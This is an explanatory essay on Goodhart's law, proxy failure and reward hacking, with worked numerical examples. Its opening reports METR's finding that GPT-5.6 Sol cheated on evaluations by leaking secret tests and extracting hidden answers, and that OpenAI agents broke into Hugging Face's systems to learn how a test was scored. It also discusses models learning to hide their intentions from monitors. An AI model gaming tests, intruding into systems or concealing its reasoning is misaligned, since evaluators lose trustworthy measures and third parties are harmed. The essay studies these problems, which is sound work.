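Some models exploit the test itself, which they wouldn't need to do if they had memorised the solution. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

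METR was trying to measure the model's **time horizon**, the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. Length means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

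The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

An invented example shows how one set of results can give such different answers. A model attempts ten tasks of each length.

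| Length of task | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops from 70 per cent at one hour to 40 per cent at four, and passes 50 per cent at about two and a half hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent even for the longest tasks, so the horizon is beyond 16 hours and can't be measured with these tests. If the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, the horizon is about eight hours, but that figure depends heavily on the three remaining attempts at the longest tasks, one of which succeeded. METR had a similar problem, because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of its most informative long tasks.

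Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated would be fair if it cheated at random, but a model may well cheat most on tasks it can't solve. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities, and notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

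METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The amount of detected cheating is also a proxy. METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved. Further training might have removed the cheating or taught the model to avoid detection, and an evaluator who sees only the lower count can't tell which. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since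 such training could teach a model to hide its intentions there.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the incident, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Understanding the scoring program may let an agent pass many tasks without solving any, while obtaining one answer lets it pass only one. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to infer the aim from records of what the agents wrote and did, so they could not establish what in the agents' training had produced it.

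## What the formulations share and where they differ

Different versions of Goodhart's law fit different cases. One version fits an AI agent that breaks into a company to find out how a test works, and another fits a treasurer who bought certificates of deposit in 1972 because they paid well. The table compares the four original statements with the later theorems, which take up two rows because noise and omission make proxies fail in different ways.

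| Formulation | What is linked to what | Who or what applies the pressure | Must anyone react? | What fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart | Any two quantities that have moved together, such as money and incomes | An authority that wants control | The sentence leaves this open, but in Britain banks and companies did | The correlation | None in the sentence itself; he advised the Bank to watch a narrower measure |
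| Lucas | Policy and people's decisions, through a fitted equation | A new policy rule | Yes, people who look ahead | The equation's parameters | Model what policy leaves alone, and announce the rule |
| Campbell | A social indicator and the work it monitors | Decisions based on the indicator | Yes, the people under judgement | The indicator, the monitored work or both | Outside measurement, and no evaluation of individuals |
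| Strathern | An exam result and a student's performance | The expectation that everyone will reach a standard | Yes, though they may react honestly | The power to discriminate | Finer marks or a separate test |
| Theorems on noise | A proxy and a goal that differ by a random amount | Strict selection, or training | No | The correlation among the selected and, with heavy tails, most of the gain in the goal | Select less strictly, and limit extreme errors |
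| Theorems on omission | A proxy and the attributes it leaves out | A system that pushes the proxy to its limit | No | The goal itself | Stop early, or change the proxy along the way |

In every row, someone uses a relationship between two quantities and gets less from it than they expected. This similarity is real, but knowing about it doesn't help anyone predict what will go wrong or decide what to do about it.

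Evidence for one formulation often doesn't support another. A researcher who finds that a 2:1 (an upper second-class degree) no longer separates students has confirmed Strathern's claim, but the students may all have learned more. Two variables can also be perfectly correlated under each of two policies even if the parameters relating them change between the policies, as Lucas described.

### Could old records have given a warning?

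Selection does not change the average goal value at a given score, E[G | M = m]. In the invented class, Finn scored 90 and had mastered 80 per cent of the syllabus, both before and after the university picked him. A university with past records of scores and mastery could have predicted how far its top-scoring applicants would fall short of their scores, though it would need an enormous number of records if the discrepancy between score and mastery were heavy-tailed.

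When people react to a measure, the average relationship between the measure and what it is meant to track can change. For example, after students are drilled for a test, a given score can indicate less knowledge than before, and records from before the drilling cannot show how much less. Equations fitted to past data have the same weakness when policy changes.

When a proxy omits something that matters, old records don't help even if nobody reacts to the proxy. A robot that trades away the last of an omitted attribute reaches a state that nobody has observed. More data of the old kind helps when the problem is noise, but the other problems require finding out what people could do in response or what the proxy leaves out.

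A fall in E[G | M = m] isn't proof of gaming, however. Among the eight students who came to expect a 2:1, only one had a mark of 67 at first, and that student's knowledge was 70. Afterwards four students had a mark of 67, and their average knowledge was 65.5. Nobody had cheated or knew less than before. The average fell because more students of middling knowledge were now close enough to 67 to reach it with a little luck.

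### Goodhart's own comparison with Lucas

Goodhart admits that Lucas had a theory and he did not. But in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, he argues that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is "rather more general". An authority that has set a target often wants to show that it has met it, so it may change its own behaviour or do nothing when it sees the people it regulates manipulating the figures.

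Lucas's equations can't represent this, because they model the government only as a rule, with no reputation to protect. The entry gives no example. The English hospital targets might be one, since the government published star ratings without systematically auditing the figures behind them, though that doesn't show that ministers preferred not to know. The 1975 sentence doesn't mention authorities that want to look successful, so this idea is better read as a later addition than as part of the original claim.

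Lucas's argument is more general in other respects. It covers policies that involve no target or proxy, such as the temporary tax credit. Unlike Goodhart's sentence, it also gives economists a way to calculate how much behaviour will change.

The two also differ over expectations. In his memoir, Goodhart accepts that people will not keep making the same systematic error forever. But he thinks that stronger versions of rational expectations, in which everyone knows the true model of the economy, "go too far". He prefers to assume that people learn, largely from one another. That assumption fits the British episode fairly well, because households departed from the old equation later than companies did.

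Goodhart believes his law spread because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique. He credits others, including the economists K. A. Chrystal and P. D. Mizen, with turning it into a serious part of social science. In a 2003 volume of essays in his honour, Chrystal and Mizen wrote about the law's origins, meaning and implications for monetary policy, its original field. Hoskin and Strathern applied it to accountability and exams.

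### Who came first?

Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell probably deserves priority, because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Jerome Ravetz also had a similar idea before Goodhart's speech, though he did not state it as a law. His 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* discusses how skilled people can pursue their own goals at the expense of an assigned task when its aims are complex or subtle. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) goes back to Robert Merton's 1940 work on bureaucracies.

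If "Goodhart's law" means that people corrupt the measures used to judge them, Campbell had the idea first. Goodhart has a better claim to the idea that a statistical relationship may break down when policymakers try to use it to control the economy, which he and Crockett published in 1970. Campbell's first versions date from a year earlier, but they concerned the corruption of indicators, which did not happen to the figures for M3, a measure of the money supply.

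### The case for a single phenomenon

John and colleagues make the most ambitious case that all these failures are the same phenomenon. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials worried about plague paid residents for rat tails. Tailless rats were soon running through the city, perhaps because catchers had spared them to breed, and some people farmed rats for the reward. When the payments stopped, the farmers released their rats.

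The paper analyses such cases in terms of a **regulator**, which has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select **agents**. The regulator and agents don't have to be people. Peahens select peacocks by their plumage, which is a proxy for the quality of their offspring. In the brain, bursts of dopamine are a proxy for the value of an action, and addictive drugs can trigger them directly, regardless of the drugs' effect on the person's health.

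John and colleagues argue that pressure towards **proxy failure** arises when a regulator rewards or selects agents by the proxy and there are many ways to raise the proxy, not all of which serve the goal equally well. In Hanoi, killing a rat raised the number of tails and reduced the number of rats, while farming rats raised only the number of tails. Clearing rubbish might have reduced the number of rats, but it earned nothing. Agents tend to find whatever raises the proxy most easily. John and colleagues think this is more likely in more complex systems, but say that nobody has yet rigorously tested this.

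In a 2023 summary for the University of Bonn, they write that the pressure need not make a measure useless. A company whose managers chase meaningless indicators will eventually go bankrupt, which limits how far the indicators can drift. Some animal signals depend so directly on the quality they advertise that no animal can fake them.

This account fits Campbell's cases and the theorems on omission well. It also fits the noise theorems if luck counts as a way to raise a score. But the paper also lists the Lucas critique as an example, with economic growth as the goal and interest and inflation rates as the proxies. In Lucas's tax example, the government wanted firms to buy more equipment, and they bought even more than forecast. The forecast was wrong, but no proxy diverged from its goal. Goodhart's own case also fits poorly. The first condition did not hold, because nobody rewarded the British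 banks for a particular value of M3.

### What the commentators objected to

Several of the 20 commentaries published with the paper questioned who decides what the goal is. Nonacs argued that a peahen's real goal is to have as many descendants as possible. She is not making a mistake when she chooses a mate with a splendid tail, because sons who inherit it will attract mates. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, similarly argued that addiction is a failure for the person but a success for the dopamine system.

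John and colleagues largely accept this. They reply that a proxy fails only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that for any system one can find some goal by which nothing has failed. This weakens the claim that a single law applies to everything from governments to peacocks, because in the biological cases the theorist chooses the goal. It matters little for the account of Hanoi, where the officials had said what they wanted.

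Fernández-Dols argued that the goal itself is often the problem. The officials in Hanoi were trying to recreate France in Vietnam, and a better way of counting rats would not have made that goal sensible. John and colleagues agree that some goals should be abandoned, but think he goes too far in blaming goals rather than proxies.

In response to other commentators who described measures that were poor from the start, John and colleagues distinguished two kinds of proxy failure. In **closed** proxy failure, pursuing a proxy makes the proxy worse. In **open** proxy failure, the proxy doesn't achieve the goal for some other reason, such as covering too little. Their original theory covered only closed failure. They stress that the two kinds can need opposite remedies, since relying more on the proxy may help with an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

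John and colleagues apply this distinction to a commentary by Szocik on quotas against racism and sexism. Szocik objected that quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. That is an open failure, and the natural response would be to use quotas more widely. Szocik also warned that quotas can provoke a backlash or create an illusion of success. These would be closed failures, and stricter quotas could worsen them. John and colleagues believe the evidence favours quotas overall, but the complaint that quotas don't work could justify either expanding or abandoning them.

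### Is "tend to collapse" too vague?

Goodhart's 1975 sentence does not specify how much pressure breaks a regularity, how long this takes, or how weak the relationship must become to count as collapsed. The word "tend" also means that no single counterexample can refute the claim.

The firmer 1997 wording, which omits "tend to", is easy to refute. An engineer can control the pressure in a sealed boiler through its temperature for years without the relationship breaking down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that selecting on a proxy can even strengthen its correlation with the goal when the goal has a sufficiently heavy tail.

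The milder version is testable if it claims that regularities an authority uses for control break down more often than similar ones that nobody uses. Goodhart's observation about central banks' preferred measures of money had roughly this form.

But the comparison is biased, because according to Goodhart's encyclopedia entry each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes. Suppose a country has five measures of money that are equally good guides to incomes, but luck makes some look better than others in past data. If the luck is normally distributed, the best-looking measure will on average look 1.16 standard deviations better than it is. In new data, the chosen measure will on average get worse by 1.16 standard deviations and the other four will improve by 0.29, even if the central bank does nothing except choose. This regression to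 the mean could explain why the chosen measure deteriorated more than the others, but not why it would end up worse than them, and it could hardly produce errors as large as those for British M3.

The theory of proxy failure has a similar problem, because it fits either outcome. If a proxy diverges from the goal, one can say the pressure was too strong, and if it doesn't, that some constraint counteracted the pressure. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the pressure and the constraints before they knew the outcome.

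More specific claims are easier to test. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to small samples could easily have failed to fit much larger ones. Jacob and Levitt could have found that cheating in Chicago did not rise with the stakes.

### Precise conditions can still be the wrong ones

Nobody can accuse the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell of vagueness, but Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that its condition doesn't identify the cases where a proxy does harm. In one of his examples the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources limit the two so that

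2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Neither x nor y can fall below zero. Maximising the proxy always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, which gives a goal value of about 4.25. If x and y both start at 3, the goal falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, but the theorem implies a large loss only if y can fall far enough, and here y can't.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. If x + y is compressed into a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how states are ranked, the proxy misleads in exactly the same way, but the condition no longer holds. He therefore considers the condition too weak in one way and too strong in another, and proposes two alternatives.

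He borrows the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues but uses it for proxies that lead to bad outcomes. They use it for any divergence of the proxy from the goal, so by their definition a proxy can fail while the goal is still improving.

### Failures that make good stories

People tell stories about cobras and rat tails because the schemes went wrong in a memorable way, but they have little to write about when a measure works as intended. Suppose organisations adopt 1,000 targets and 100 fail. If half of the failures and one in a hundred of the successes become known, the public hears of 50 failures and 9 successes, and may conclude that targets fail 85 per cent of the time.

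The long list of cases in John and colleagues' paper can't correct for this, because they collected examples in which somebody had already claimed a failure. The list is good evidence that proxies fail in many fields, but not of how often they fail. Studies that also count the proxies that hold give less dramatic results. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, for example, performance on the true goal began to fall as the proxy was optimized in about a fifth of cases.

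Some failures also escape notice, because a gamed measure looks good. Even Jacob and Levitt's method missed much of the cheating they simulated. So anecdotes may exaggerate how often targets fail in general while understating how often people game a particular target. Calling the pattern a law suggests a known regularity, but nobody has measured one across fields.

### Does an AI system that exploits its reward count?

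Many cases of reward hacking fit Goodhart's 1975 wording of the law. A reward model depends on an observed relationship between features of an answer and human preferences, and developers use it to control another model's behavior. When Gao and colleagues optimized a model heavily against such a reward, the relationship broke down.

The mechanism differs from Goodhart's, though. In his case, British banks and companies already had their own aims when the Bank of England changed the rules. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, training itself produced the behaviour that exploited the reward, so no second party with earlier aims was needed to explain it. The theorems on noise and omission describe this better than Goodhart's account does. When Goodhart wrote about machine learning with Hennessy, he studied people who manipulate the data a model uses, which is much closer to his original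 case.

Goodhart's original wording describes the collapse of an observed statistical regularity, but some rewards aren't based on one. Sahoo and Shenk, for example, rewarded their legal model for features they never showed to accompany correct answers.

A finished model that cheats on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is more like Campbell's teachers. It can affect both the work and the evidence that evaluators see, so it makes sense to protect the scoring program from the model, much as schools keep answer sheets away from teachers. The comparison doesn't require the model to have a teacher's motives. Goodhart's point about authorities applies to the people involved, because a developer who wants to report a high score has a reason not to look too closely at how the model got it.

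### A wrong remedy for a waiting list

In *Goodhart's Law or Duck Shoving*, Young (2025) describes a surgical department with a six-month limit on waiting times. When patients reach six months without an operation, the department restarts the clock by sending them back to the specialist for reassessment. It therefore meets its target even though the patients are still waiting.

Young gives no figures, so suppose that 100 patients join the list every month and wait a year. The specialists have 250 hours a month. An operation takes two hours and a reassessment half an hour, and the reassessments have no medical purpose.

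When every department reports 100 per cent success, the measure no longer separates good departments from bad ones. An official who sees this might think of Strathern's 2:1 and tighten the limit to four months. If waits had really fallen, the stricter limit would again show which departments were faster. But they have not fallen, and the new limit means that each patient needs two reassessments a year instead of one.

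| Response | Reassessments a month | Operations a month | Monthly change in the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the six-month limit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tighten the limit to four months | 200 | 75 | +25 |
| Count from the first referral, with no resets | 0 | 125 | −25 |

As the list grows, some patients wait long enough to need a third reassessment, which leaves even less time for operations. The department still reports 100 per cent. Treating the problem as noise and averaging the reports over more months would not help, since the average would also be 100 per cent. Adding a measure of surgical quality might be worthwhile for other reasons, but the resets would continue.

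This is the kind of problem Campbell described, in which the people being judged control the record. If the clock starts at the first referral, the reported success rate drops from 100 per cent to zero, which looks like a disaster but only reveals waits that already existed. The list then shrinks from 1,200 patients to 750 over 18 months, and a new patient can expect an operation within six months. The official could have diagnosed the problem correctly at the start by asking a few patients when they had first seen the specialist.
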